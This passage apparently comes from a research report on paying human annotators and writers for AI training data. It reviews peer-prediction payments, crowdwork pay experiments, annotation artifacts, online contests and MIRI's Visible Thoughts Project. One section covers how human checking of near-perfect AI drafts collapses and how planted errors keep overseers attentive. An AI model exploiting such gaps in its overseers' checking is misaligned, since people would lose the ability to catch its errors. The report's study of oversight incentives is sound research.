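Their proof doesn't cover the last row of the table. They assume that annotators can't collude because they don't know who their partners are, and that a report made without effort contains no information about the item. Annotators who sort by length can match each other's reports without any contact because they use the same obvious shortcut, and they earn nearly three times as much as the careful pair.

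The method also becomes less practical when one answer is rare. If 95 per cent of items are good, the average reward for careful work falls from 0.18 to 0.034. To cover 10 cents of effort per item, the buyer must multiply rewards by about $2.90 instead of 56 cents, so an annotator's pay on each item depends far more on luck.

Differences of taste are another difficulty. Dasgupta and Ghosh assume that each item has a true quality, even though nobody can observe it. An honest annotator whose taste is the opposite of the partner's would produce the same agreement as the person in the fourth row, and would lose money by answering sincerely. A buyer who uses such a rule to collect opinions on contested questions may be paying people to guess the majority view.

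*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) applies the idea to written answers from language models. It scores each answer by how much it helps another model predict a third model's answer to the same question. A buyer could try this on text written by people. But a story unlike anyone else's would help little with the prediction and so score low, even though the dataset may lack such stories.

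### Judging people who compare answers

The same problem is harder when annotators choose between two model answers. Liu and colleagues assume that each annotator pays attention to some share of the comparisons and guesses at random on the rest. They calculated how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a fully attentive annotator from one who guesses on some items. On three of four preference datasets, it took between 100 and 500 labels per annotator, even for an ideal expert who knew how the whole population would vote. Most of the comparisons were close calls, so careful and careless labels looked much the same. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week, a buyer who can afford that much expert time might as well have the experts do the labelling.

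One proposed check is to show annotators some comparisons twice and count how often they repeat the same choice. If a fully attentive person gives the same answer 95 per cent of the time, someone who guesses on a fifth of the items will do so 86 per cent of the time. This check needs no expert time and doesn't penalise unusual tastes. However, it catches only random carelessness, so an annotator who always picks the longer answer would pass perfectly.

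Anonymous users of a chatbot are harder still to assess, because the company can't choose their questions or make them answer twice. In *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025), each user sees two answers from different models, one known to be better than the other. If attentive people prefer the stronger model's answer 70 per cent of the time, a user who chooses it 70 times in 100 is probably reading, and one who chooses it 50 times is probably clicking at random. After only ten comparisons the two kinds of user would be hard to tell apart. The company has to estimate the 70 per cent figure itself, which Cai and Li think its engineers or language experts can do with a few tens of comparisons.

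The method filters data and involves no payments. Its simplest form assumes that every user's questions favour the stronger model equally, so someone who asks about subjects the weaker model handles well would look inattentive. If a company paid users by this score, users would also have a reason to learn the stronger model's style and choose its answers without reading them.

Some annotators have no preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, especially on questions about values. In their data, removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgement of harmfulness on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Paying for consistency could make annotators without preferences harder to notice, since they can consistently follow an arbitrary rule.

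Some contributors have strong opinions and exaggerate them to pull the model towards their own views. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes training rules that remove the advantage of misreporting, but a stronger guarantee of honest reports can mean a worse final model.

### When the AI draft is almost always right

Many labelling platforms now show annotators a model's answer and ask them to correct it. This saves time but makes careful checking much more expensive to reward.

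Suppose 1 per cent of AI drafts are wrong, checking an item takes effort that a worker values at 50 cents, and the buyer pays a bonus for every correct item. Checking changes the result only when the draft is wrong, so it raises the worker's chance of earning the bonus by one percentage point. The bonus must be at least $50 per item to make checking worthwhile, yet a worker who never checks still collects it on 99 items in 100. For 10,000 items, the buyer would pay about $500,000 in bonuses to get $5,000 worth of checking. If only one draft in 1,000 is wrong, the bonus must rise to $500 per item.

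Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton business school called this the human-AI contracting paradox. According to the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm may respond by accepting occasional AI failures or by choosing a less reliable system that keeps people alert. An AI that is predictably weak at certain tasks is easier to oversee, because people know where to look.

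*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) shows that better-designed bonuses can't fully solve the problem. The proof covers any payment that depends only on accuracy and rises with it, including payments based on thresholds, random inspections, ordinary check items or agreement with other workers. As the AI's error rate *p* falls towards zero, a bonus proportional to accuracy must grow at least as fast as 1/*p*. If workers are indifferent to risk, the payment under any other rule in this class must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of 1/*p*, which is much slower but still has no upper limit.

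A similar calculation applies to the threat of dismissal. If the buyer verifies one item in 20, a worker who approves every draft unread gets caught on only 0.05 per cent of items. Checking that costs the worker 50 cents an item would be worthwhile only if getting caught meant losing at least $1,000.

Yin and colleagues' remedy is for the buyer to replace some of the AI's answers with wrong ones and pay a bonus only when the worker corrects them. With errors planted in 5 per cent of items and a $10 bonus for each correction, the worker earns an average of 50 cents per item checked, however good the AI is. The bonuses for 10,000 items come to $5,000, a hundredth of the earlier sum. The buyer also has to prepare the planted errors, and it learns nothing new from the 500 items that contain them.

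Workers must not be able to recognise a planted error without doing the checking. The most convincing planted errors are real mistakes that the AI made and people corrected, but a buyer may not have many. Altering the AI's current answers is easier at scale, but the changes are more likely to look artificial. Workers who only suspect which items are planted will still make some effort on the others, while those who can always tell have no reason to check anything else.

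Yin and colleagues tested the scheme in simulations built on a US election survey and protein data. It cost 70 to 80 per cent less than standard methods for estimates of the same precision. It still outperformed them when the simulated workers responded to pay only 25 to 75 per cent as strongly as the buyer had assumed. But simulated workers follow the model's rules, so these results don't show how real annotators would react.

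The scheme works best when the buyer controls the AI draft, because workers who secretly use their own model never see the planted errors. In that case, the buyer can add tasks that current models are known to get wrong, but Yin and colleagues warn that this may distort the mix of items in the dataset.

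## Controlled experiments on pay, training and the quality of crowdwork

Researchers have tested how real people respond to pay, often on Mechanical Turk, and for several years the results seemed to contradict one another.

### More pay, more work

Winter Mason and Duncan Watts ran two experiments on Mechanical Turk in 2009. Better-paid workers chose to complete more tasks but did no better on each one. They also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them further. Psychologists call this anchoring, which means that people judge what is fair by the first figure they see. The payment rule made more difference than the rate. A quota, which pays only for a set amount of finished work, produced better work for less money than an equivalent piece rate.

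Horton and Chilton (2010), in *The Labor Economics of Paid Crowdsourcing*, followed with experiments on the lowest wage workers would accept. Workers responded clearly to how much a task paid but hardly at all to how long it took, and many seemed to aim for round sums, such as multiples of five cents. Workers paid by the piece may therefore accept a longer task at the same price without noticing that their hourly wage has fallen.

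Telling workers that their work serves a good cause seems to have much the same effect as money did in Mason and Watts's study. Vaughan's tutorial *Making Better Use of the Crowd* (2016) describes an experiment in which Dana Chandler and Adam Kapelner asked people to label medical images. Workers who were told that they were marking tumour cells to help medical researchers labelled more images than workers who were told nothing about the purpose, but their labels were not significantly more accurate. A third group, who knew that the researchers would throw their labels away, labelled about as many images as the uninformed group and made more mistakes. Horvitz, Schwamb and colleagues compared unpaid volunteers with paid workers on a difficult task from a real science project. The two groups could perform comparably if the task was well designed, and changing the pay scheme let the buyer trade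 quality for speed.

### When a bonus improves the work

Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015), in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, tried to find out why quality bonuses had worked in some earlier studies but not in others. They paid 1,000 Mechanical Turk workers 50 cents each to proofread an article of 500 to 700 words, in which they had planted 20 spelling mistakes. Some workers could earn another $1 by finding at least 75 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. Others got the extra dollar however many mistakes they found, and the rest were told nothing about a bonus.

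Both kinds of bonus raised the average number of mistakes found by 1.3. Each additional mistake found cost the buyer 77 cents with the unconditional bonus but 36 cents with the conditional one, because only about 47 per cent of workers earned it. Both improvements only just reached statistical significance, so the true effects could be considerably smaller or larger.

The size of the bonus also mattered. In a follow-up with 451 workers, a 5-cent bonus had no effect, while larger ones helped, with diminishing returns. This may explain some of the earlier disagreement. *Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared fourteen incentive schemes and found little difference between most of them, but the bonus was only 3 cents on a base of 30. In 2013, Ming Yin, Yiling Chen and a colleague found that the size of the bonus made no difference. They offered between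 4 and 32 cents on a base of 1 cent, so even their smallest bonus may have been enough, and they had no group without a bonus for comparison.

The $2,000 quality bonus in the $20,000 commission is two thirds of the base payment. This is larger than the 10 per cent bonus that failed in the proofreading task but smaller than the 100 and 200 per cent bonuses that Ho and colleagues also tried.

They then tested whether a $1 bonus also worked on other tasks.

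| Task | Workers | Did slower workers do better? | Effect of a $1 quality bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proofreading an article | 1,000 | Yes, 0.42 more mistakes found per minute | 1.3 more mistakes found, out of 20 |
| Spotting differences in 20 pairs of images | 800 assigned to four pay schemes | Yes, 0.17 more right answers per minute | Better than the same pay without conditions |
| Transcribing handwriting | 220 | No clear relation | No clear effect; accuracy was already 95 per cent |
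| Transcribing heavily accented speech | 400 | No clear relation | No clear effect, from 75 per cent accuracy |

Bonuses helped on the two tasks where people who took longer did better, which Ho and colleagues call effort-responsive tasks. Most people could already read the handwriting, so there was little left to improve. The speech left plenty of room for improvement, but an extra dollar apparently didn't help workers understand an accent they couldn't make out. This is only a correlation across four tasks, and people who take longer may simply be more careful.

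It is hard to tell in advance which tasks are effort-responsive. Vaughan, one of the researchers, says they often guessed wrong. They recommend running a small pilot at a flat rate and plotting each worker's time against the quality of their work. A buyer of annotated dialogue could do this with a few short samples, if reviewers can score them consistently.

### What workers believe about the rule

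Half the workers in the proofreading experiment were also promised their base pay if they found even one mistake. Among workers offered no bonus, those with this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes than those without it. Workers whose submissions were rejected on Mechanical Turk lost the fee and some reputation, so many seem to have treated an ordinary flat fee as if it depended on quality.

Ho and colleagues add such beliefs to the standard economic model. A worker who receives a base payment *p* and may receive a bonus *b* chooses the quality *q* that maximises

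*p* · P(base | *q*) + *b* · P(bonus | *q*) − *c*(*q*),

where *c*(*q*) is the cost of the effort and the two probabilities are the worker's own guesses about whether the buyer will pay. Suppose better notes would cost one of the four writers $600 worth of effort. If she thinks they would raise her chance of the $2,000 bonus from 50 to 90 per cent, they are worth $800 to her and she writes them. If she doubts that the reviewers will notice, and expects her chance to rise only to 70 per cent, they are worth $400 and she doesn't bother. The contract is the same in both cases.

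The model may explain why higher pay improved proofreading but not the work in Mason and Watts's experiments. Workers who are unsure how much they must do to be paid will do more when more money is at stake. Ho and colleagues think that workers in some of the earlier studies already knew what work would be accepted, either because the task was easy or because the instructions made it clear.

In another test, with 585 workers, some were offered a bonus for finding at least five mistakes and others for finding at least 25 per cent of the mistakes that other workers found. The article contained 20 mistakes, so the two targets were nearly the same, but workers under the percentage rule found 1.9 more mistakes. They didn't know how many there were and may have aimed high to be safe. A bonus for finding every mistake that others found produced no clear improvement, perhaps because some workers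 gave up.

Any extra work a buyer gets by keeping standards vague probably won't last, because workers talk to each other. Vaughan and her colleagues asked 10,354 Mechanical Turk workers to identify others they communicated with, and about 13 per cent had at least one connection, mostly through online forums. Workers used these forums to discuss which buyers were good or bad. They could also share the answers to check items. Dasgupta and Ghosh's assumption that annotators can't coordinate therefore looks less safe on such a platform.

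Ye, You and Robert argue in *When Does More Money Work* (2017) that pay improves work when it makes workers feel fairly treated. They paid 152 people either 40 cents or $1 for about eight minutes of work, which included clicking a moving button as often as possible for two minutes. The better-paid group rated their pay as fairer, at 3.6 on a five-point scale compared with 2.9. A statistical analysis suggested that pay affected the number of clicks through perceived fairness. But the better-paid group didn't click more overall, and the correlation between pay and clicks was −0.05. The researchers also ran the two pay levels at different times instead of assigning people at random, which makes this weaker evidence than the proofreading experiment. Pay had a clearer effect on satisfaction, which may matter to a buyer who wants people to return.

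### Paying raters according to their peers

Two of the better-performing schemes in Shaw and colleagues' comparison relied on other workers' answers, and both produced more accurate answers than the control condition. One cut workers' pay when they disagreed with their peers. The other asked workers to predict their peers' answers and paid them for correct predictions, much as the Bayesian truth serum does.

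Faltings and colleagues (2014), in *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation*, tested a related bonus, the peer truth serum, on questions where workers tend to make the same mistake. Collecting more answers to such questions doesn't help, because the majority is wrong. The bonus corrected the bias and raised accuracy by up to 80 per cent.

Both experiments used questions with right answers, so neither result shows how such payments would work on matters of taste.

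### Feedback while people work

In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) studied a task where a flat fee is unfair because the work varies from one item to the next. Mechanical Turk workers drew a box around every face in a photograph, and some photographs had 14 faces. Accuracy fell as the number of faces rose.

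Paying for each face didn't help, and neither did a bonus at the end, splitting the job into smaller steps, or passing one worker's boxes to the next for improvement. The only method that worked was including check items and showing workers how accurate they had been as soon as they finished each one. The best version tested workers at the start and throughout the task, with warnings and bonuses based on their results. It improved accuracy by 7.5 per cent over the original task and by 5.7 per cent over a basic version of the same feedback.

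Money may have failed here because people didn't know what they were getting wrong. Hettiachchi and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ujwal Gadiraju and colleagues in which training improved performance by 5 per cent and cut the time taken by 40 per cent across four kinds of task. A story about AI conduct has no answer key, but a buyer could give new writers a few sample passages with an editor's corrections before they begin.

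### Teaching people to write difficult questions

These experiments all concern labels, clicks or corrections. Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues (2021) ran a randomised trial on writing, reported in *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol*. They assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four groups, each of which wrote about 1,500 multiple-choice questions. Workers wrote two questions about each short passage they read, with four possible answers per question.

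The baseline group did only this, for $3.50 per passage, which took 12 to 15 minutes. A second group received $4 and also explained the reasoning each question required. The other two groups took a tutorial and then wrote in three small practice rounds. After each round, graders scored the questions for clarity, creativity, plausible wrong answers and how closely someone would have to read the passage. The best 80 per cent of writers moved on and received individual feedback and bonuses, which rose from $5 to $10. Researchers did all the grading in one of these groups. In the other, they graded only the tutorial and the first round, and the best-scoring workers graded the rest. About a fifth of the 150 people who finished the tutorial qualified for the final round.

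Nangia and colleagues measured difficulty by comparing people's accuracy with that of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model. Models have improved so much since then that these figures are useful only for ranking the four groups, not for judging how hard the questions would be today.

| Group | Cost per question | How far the model trailed people, in percentage points | Model's accuracy with the question hidden |
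|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $1.75 | 7.0 | 70% |
| Written explanations | $2.00 | 5.5 | 58% |
| Training, mostly graded by workers | $5.00 | 9.7 | 58% |
| Training, graded by researchers | $3.76 | 13.9 | 52% |

The difficulty figures cover only questions on which every annotator agreed. Training with expert grading doubled the gap between people and the model, but it also led to more disagreement about the answers. Of 500 questions sampled from each group, 340 from the baseline group and 271 from the expert-graded group got unanimous answers. If only those questions count as usable, each cost $2.57 in the baseline group and $6.94 in the expert-graded group, excluding pay for the graders and the people who checked the answers.

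Most of the difference is the fixed cost of training. Once trained, the writers charged the same $1.75 per question as everyone else. If they had written ten times as many questions, training would have added about 20 cents to each one instead of $2.01.

The successful method combined teaching, selection and bonuses, so the trial can't show how much each contributed. Who graded the questions may also have mattered, because the worker-graded group had the same tutorial, bonuses and cut-offs but still wrote easier questions. The researchers agreed with each other fairly well about what made a good question, scoring 0.65 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, while the workers scored 0.33. In the worker-graded group, the difficulty of the questions rose most after the first round, the only practice round that researchers had graded. Worker grading was also the most expensive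 option, because each question needed five paid reviews.

The explanations were a failure. Of the 100 that Nangia and colleagues read, 48 were copies or near-copies of others, nearly all of them trivial, such as a remark that the question required good knowledge. Workers got an extra 25 cents per explanation, but nobody checked what they wrote and no bonus depended on it. The multitask model predicts this result, and a buyer who pays for notes on dialogue without reading them should expect something similar.

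Difficult test questions were not clearly better training material. When the researchers trained RoBERTa on one group's questions and tested it on the others', no group's questions had a real advantage, though the sets may have been too small to show one. A cheaper way to get hard questions may be to ask for particular types. Two older datasets whose creators had asked for causal or temporal reasoning were harder than all four groups' questions. But those datasets also drew on other kinds of text, such as blogs and fiction, which could explain some of the difference.

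### Habits that models pick up

The last column of the table measures annotation artifacts, which are patterns in how people write examples that let a model find the right answer without doing the task. Suchin Gururangan and colleagues documented them in 2018 in datasets of sentence pairs, for which workers read one sentence and wrote another that followed from it, contradicted it or did neither. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is often to add a word such as "not", so a model can learn to predict contradiction from negation while making little use of the first sentence.

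Nangia and colleagues tested for artifacts by giving the model a passage and four answers without the question. Random guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time. The model was right 70 per cent of the time on the baseline questions, which suggests that the wrong answers were often easy to rule out. It was right 52 per cent of the time on the expert-graded questions. In every group the right answer also tended to be longer than the wrong ones, and always choosing the longest answer was correct about a third of the time.

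Changing the writing task can reduce artifacts. In *New Protocols and Negative Results for Textual Entailment Data Collection*, Bowman and colleagues (2020) collected 8,500 sentence pairs under each of five procedures. Some procedures gave workers an existing sentence to start from instead of a blank box. This took about as long and largely removed the link between negation and contradiction, without introducing a new pattern of similar strength. But none of the new procedures produced better training data than the ordinary one. The same year, Clara Vania and colleagues used software to find the pairs, so workers only had to label them. This didn't produce better training data than human writing either.

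Mor Geva, Yoav Goldberg and Jonathan Berant showed in 2019 that models trained on crowdworkers' text learn to rely on the habits of particular writers. Such a model can do well on new examples by the same writers but worse on examples by other people. Nangia and colleagues kept a large pool of writers in the final round for this reason. The problem would be greater in the $20,000 commission, because each writer supplies a quarter of the text. The group could test for it by training a model on three writers' dialogues and testing it on the fourth's. If the model does much worse on the fourth's, it has probably learned the three writers' habits instead of the behaviour they were describing.

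### Writers who review each other

For *SQuALITY* (2022), Wang and colleagues paid skilled writers, rather than anonymous platform workers, to summarise short stories and review each other's summaries. *Exploration of Plan-Guided Summarization for Narrative Texts* (2025), which uses the dataset, reports 127 stories with four summaries each. The stories average about 7,650 tokens and the summaries about 590.

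Peer review suits this task because much of the work is reading. A reviewer new to the story would need about 23 minutes to read it before judging a summary of about 440 words. Someone who has just summarised the same story can start immediately. A buyer of dialogues could similarly save reviewing time by giving several writers the same scenario, but the dialogues would be less varied.

Reviewers who compete with the people they review have a reason to mark them down, so it seems safer to pay for reviewing separately than to divide one pot of bonuses by rank. The buyer should also check that reviewers agree with each other, since Nangia and colleagues' worker-graders gave inconsistent scores even though they were the best writers in their group. *SQuALITY* describes a dataset and doesn't test peer review against an alternative, so it can't show how much the reviews improved the summaries.

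Experimental evidence supports outside criticism in general. Steven Dow and colleagues found in 2012 that crowdworkers wrote better product reviews when they assessed their own work or received an assessment from someone else. Those who received an outside assessment revised more. But product reviews are short, and criticizing a long manuscript takes far more time.

### From nine minutes to two months

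The tasks in Ho and colleagues' experiments took 8.8 minutes on average, while MIRI expected a skilled author to spend two months on one transcript. At least one effect of pay found in a longer job did not appear in a short one. On oDesk, a marketplace for longer freelance work, Duncan Gilchrist and colleagues hired people at $3 an hour for a job of about three hours, then unexpectedly raised the rate to $4. These people did better work than others who were promised $4 from the start. Ho and colleagues found no such benefit from a surprise bonus in their image task. The two studies also used different platforms and tasks, but a result from a nine-minute task could easily fail to hold in longer work too.

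The experiments are probably a better guide to what goes wrong than to how much a given payment will achieve. However long the job is, a writer has little reason to work harder for a negligible bonus or to take care over notes that nobody reads. But the figure of 1.3 extra spelling mistakes is almost no use for predicting what a bonus would add to a 25,000-word set of dialogues. A freelance author with a reputation may take care without a bonus, and may also tire in ways that would not show up in a short task.

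Another difference is that some training data requires professional knowledge. Extra money didn't help people understand unfamiliar accents, and it is unlikely to help someone with no medical training write down how a good doctor reasons. For that kind of text, choosing the right writer probably matters more than how they are paid. Selection was also part of the only method that clearly worked in the writing trial.

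The workers in these experiments, which ran between 2009 and 2021, also had no capable chatbot to write for them. A bonus for quality can now reward someone for using a better model. The recommended pilot has become harder to interpret too, because a worker who pastes in a model's answer may be both the fastest and the highest-scoring participant. Mechanical Turk has closed, so researchers can't repeat the experiments on the original platform to see what has changed.

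## Field studies of innovation and design contests

Companies have bought software, logos and translations through many online contests, which let economists test the theory of prizes on people competing for real rewards. The best evidence on the effect of the number of rivals comes from TopCoder, which runs programming contests for corporate clients and for its own large community of programmers.

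### More rivals, lower scores

*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) studied TopCoder's regular contests from 2001 to 2007. Several hundred programmers usually signed up for each contest, and TopCoder divided them into rooms of at most 20. Everyone had 75 minutes to solve the same three problems but competed mainly against the people in their own room. Software scored each solution for correctness and speed.

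Most rooms held 15 to 20 people. The numbers varied because entrants seldom divided evenly into rooms and some failed to turn up, and neither had much to do with the problems or anyone's ability. The researchers could therefore compare rooms working on the same problem, adjust for skill ratings, and attribute the remaining difference in scores to the number of rivals. They had 9,661 results from 645 problems.

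| Type of problem | Change in average score per extra rival | Change in winning score per extra rival |
|---|---|---|
| All problems | −4.6 | −0.9 (not clearly different from zero) |
| One field of knowledge | −8.1 | −5.5 |
| Several fields of knowledge | −2.3 | +2.2 |

The average score was about 283 points. About half the problems drew on a single field, such as geometry, and had a standard solution method. The rest combined several fields, so it was harder to know which approach would work. On those problems, the winning score rose slightly with more rivals even though the average fell, as Terwiesch and Xu had predicted for uncertain projects. The researchers inferred effort from the scores rather than observing it directly.

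At these rates, going from 15 entrants to 20 lowers the average score by 8 per cent but raises the room's combined score by 23 per cent. The combined score matters more to a dataset buyer. In the worked example of an all-pay contest, the average falls much more, by 22 per cent, and the total rises by only 3 per cent. The comparison is rough because TopCoder's points are not the same as the model's units of quality, but the programmers seem to have reduced their effort less than the model's writers would.

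### The strongest entrants respond differently

Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti studied individual programmers in 755 rooms with cash prizes, measuring skill by TopCoder's ratings of past performance. TopCoder assigned people to rooms at random. When a room had 19 people instead of 17, the weakest programmers scored about the same and most others scored lower, but roughly the top 5 per cent scored higher. The all-pay model predicts this pattern, and a version of it fitted the scores almost as well as a flexible curve not based on theory.

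In simulations using the fitted model, enlarging rooms from 14 people to 25 lowered the average score by 41 points and raised the best by 386. If the organiser also increased each room's prize in proportion to its size, the average rose by 113 points instead. A buyer could therefore offset the discouraging effect of a large field by merging several small contests and their prizes. The estimate for the best score is less reliable, because no real room had more than 20 people and the 2011 study found no overall rise in winning scores.

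Performance also depends on who the competitors are. *When Rivalry Backfires* (2025) covers 16,846 programmers in software contests. Those randomly placed with past rivals performed better on average, but the less skilled among them performed worse.

### Logo designers who repeat themselves

A software test rewards any program that works, however ordinary, so software contests provide little evidence about variety. *Creativity Under Fire* (Gross, 2018) studied 122 logo contests, each with a single prize. The average contest offered $250 and attracted 96 designs from 33 designers in eight days. Clients rated designs from one to five stars during the contest and picked the winner at the end. Gross used image-comparison software to score how closely each design resembled the designer's earlier ones, from 0 (no similarity) to 1 (a match).

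After receiving their first five-star rating, designers usually submitted a near copy of the rated design. The similarity score rose by about 0.9 compared with designers who had only low ratings. If a rival also had a five-star design, the increase was about half as large. Designers with top ratings were most likely to try something new when they faced one equally strong rival and had roughly even odds of winning. Heavier competition made them more likely to stop submitting.

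Gross estimated these effects using the timing of the ratings. Clients logged in at irregular times, so some designers knew that they or a rival had a top rating while others in a similar position didn't. Designers did not respond to ratings that clients had not yet given, which is evidence that the ratings caused these effects.

Gross hired professional designers to compare the five-star logos. On average they preferred the more original ones, but they also disagreed more about them. Trying something new is risky, so a designer who is already ahead has little reason to do it. The standard all-pay model omits this effect because its contestants choose only how hard to work and learn nothing until the contest ends.

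A writer who hears early that a story is excellent may send four more like it, which is a problem for a buyer who needs variety. The organiser could require each new entry to have a different theme, or withhold scores until the deadline. But withholding scores would deprive weaker writers of useful guidance.

### A larger reward and a strong early entry

In June 2009, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2014) ran a randomised experiment on Taskcn, a Chinese contest site. They posted 120 translation tasks and 28 programming tasks, each with a prize of 100 or 300 yuan (about $15 or $44 at the time). They planted an excellent translation early in the contest for two thirds of the translation tasks. Bilingual students who didn't know the purpose of the experiment rated the translations from 1 to 7.

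The larger prize attracted more entries and raised the average quality of valid translations by about a third of a point. But people who entered several tasks did no better work when the prize was larger. The improvement came from better translators choosing the better-paid tasks. This contradicts the all-pay model, in which a bigger prize makes the same contestants produce better work. On the programming tasks, the larger prize attracted more entries but did not clearly improve their quality.

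The higher prize also raised the average cost of a translation. Without a planted entry, a 100-yuan task received about four valid translations, at about 25 yuan each, and a 300-yuan task received about six, at about 50 yuan each. A buyer who wants many adequate texts might do better with several small contests on different subjects. *Crowdsourcing and All-Pay Auctions*, an earlier study that also used Taskcn data, likewise found diminishing returns, with each further increase in the reward attracting fewer additional entrants.

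Only 533 of the 3,671 translations were valid. The others were machine translations or copies, so the raters had to reject about six entries for every one they could use. They could at least recognise the machine translations of 2009, which typically scored 2 out of 7, while valid translations scored 5.

The planted translation reduced the number of valid entries by about 1.3 per task and lowered their scores by 0.6 points. Stronger translators tended to avoid tasks that had one, and people who entered both kinds of task did worse work on those. Theory predicts that a strong early entry will deter people, but not that others will submit something worse than a translation they can already see. An organiser who wants to show writers what good work looks like should probably use an example that isn't competing for the prize.

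### Copying

Taskcn let anyone read an entry unless its author locked it with a password. Entrants locked 53 per cent of the programs but only 8 per cent of the translations. Of the 134 programs, 26 were invalid because they were incomplete or copied from earlier entries. Liu and colleagues found that invalid translations scored slightly higher on tasks with a planted entry, probably because some entrants copied that entry.

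Copying between rivals was rare in the logo contests, even though designers could see each other's work. The platform permanently banned people who copied. It also showed how many designs had each rating but not which ones, so a would-be copier couldn't tell what the client liked. Gross doesn't separate the effects of these two rules. In a writing contest, the organiser can prevent copying between rivals by keeping entries private until the deadline.

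### Why people enter

The average entrant earns very little. A $250 logo prize averages less than $8 for each of 33 designers, who submit about three designs apiece. TopCoder's cash events paid about $5,000 to around 390 people, an average of $13 each for 75 minutes of difficult programming. Only about a third of its contests offered any cash.

Boudreau and colleagues found that additional rivals lowered scores about as much in contests without cash prizes as in contests with them. TopCoder's executives told them that cash made little difference to performance. Programmers cared about beating the others in the room and about their public ratings, which firms such as Google and Microsoft used in hiring. The later study of 755 contests estimated that people would score 138 points, about half the average, if there were no reward for rank. It also found signs that programmers valued ranks down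 to tenth, although only the top two paid cash.

These motives may explain why average scores fell less steeply than in the worked example, where money is the only reason to write. They also make it risky to copy a successful platform's prize without its other rewards. A contest for stories about AI conduct could publish rankings and give every entrant useful comments, but employers are unlikely to hire someone because of their score. The programmers in these studies had also chosen to keep competing, so they probably enjoyed it more than most people would.

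### Judging without a test

TopCoder's software could score hundreds of entries in minutes. Few kinds of alignment training data can be scored this way, so most organisers would have to rely on a client's taste, a panel or a vote. In the logo contests, the winning design had the highest star rating only about two thirds of the time, partly because clients left many designs unrated. The Taskcn experiment used three raters per translation, and their agreement on quality ranged from 0.68 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect agreement. Translation is easy to judge because raters can compare each entry with the original text.

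Public voting is cheaper than a panel, but entrants can manipulate it. Xu, Xie and Burtch (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Strategic Opacity in Crowdsourced Quality Evaluations*, point out that manipulation does other harm besides producing the wrong winner. Entrants are less willing to work if they think the contest is unfair, and they learn the wrong lessons from misleading scores.

TopCoder also rewarded contestants for finding errors in each other's code. After the programming phase, they could read a rival's code and propose a test that would break it. A successful challenge earned 50 points and a failed one lost 25, so a challenge was worthwhile only when it had more than a one-in-three chance of success. A buyer of hard test questions could use a similar rule to find questions with wrong or ambiguous answers. The rule would be much less useful for stories, because a rival can't prove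 that a story is dull.

The work also differs in length. A discouraged programmer in a 75-minute contest could concentrate less, but had little to gain by leaving. A writer facing a month of work can give up after the first day or never begin. Extra rivals might therefore reduce the total amount of writing by more than the TopCoder figures suggest.

### Contests after ChatGPT

In *When Everyone Can Submit*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) show that competition in contests on Freelancer and on Kaggle, a data-science platform, rose sharply after ChatGPT appeared. They attribute this to people using AI to produce entries quickly, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

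There is little field evidence on how AI changes contest entries. *Threatened by AI* examines a design-contest platform before and after it introduced an AI design system. Afterward, unsuccessful designers entered more contests without changing the quality of their work. Successful designers submitted more designs per contest and made them more complex and emotionally expressive. These designers were competing alongside AI, so the results may not apply to people who use it to write their entries.

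AI could produce competitive entries several years ago. Boussioux, Lane and colleagues asked 145 people to judge business ideas from a human contest and from GPT-4, a 2023 model, and found the two comparable in quality (*The Crowdless Future*). The effect on variety is less clear. In a large online experiment, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues found that showing people AI-generated ideas may make a group's ideas more diverse without making individuals more creative, though the participants weren't competing for a prize (*How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, 2024).

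Design platforms have set rules on generative AI. 99designs bars it from logo, illustration and icon contests and lets the client decide in other contests, according to its help page *Can I use generative AI in Design Contests?* 48hourslogo, a smaller competitor, began letting clients decide whether to allow it in March 2026, according to its announcement, *New Feature*. Such rules work only if the organiser can tell how an entrant made the work, which is harder for prose now than it was for machine translations in 2009.

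Another response is to limit the number of contestants. Liu, Li and colleagues model an organiser who ranks applicants by ability, admits only the best, and tells those admitted how able the strongest rejected applicant was. With a single prize and linear costs, the total quality of the entries is the same however many people the organiser admits. In the worked example, admitting only two of the ten writers leaves the total quality at 0.82 and raises the quality of the best entry from 0.45 to 0.55. Reviewers then read two good texts instead of ten mostly poor ones. But the organiser must judge ability before anyone writes, perhaps from past work that a model may have helped to produce. A dataset by two writers is also likely to be less varied than one by ten.

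## The Visible Thoughts Project: a bounty and per-step contract for annotated stories

MIRI's Visible Thoughts Project ran from November 2021 to May 2024. MIRI had tried to build the dataset privately in mid-2021, but the work went too slowly, so it offered the public $20,000 for a text the length of a very long novel. By the end it was paying $10 for about a page.

### The game master's thoughts

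MIRI wanted to test whether training could make a language model easier to understand. A model that runs a text adventure takes the player's move and generates the next piece of story, but nobody can see how it chose that text. MIRI planned to train a model in two modes. In the first, the model would use the story so far to generate the game master's thoughts. In the second, it would use the story and those thoughts to generate what the player sees. Researchers could then change a thought and check whether the story changed in a sensible way.

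MIRI called each transcript a run and each round of play a step. According to MIRI's guide for writers, a step begins with the game master's planning, followed by the text the player sees and then the player's action. It ends with a sentence that restates the action as part of the story. The game master can add short thoughts after the text or the action, but often has nothing to add.

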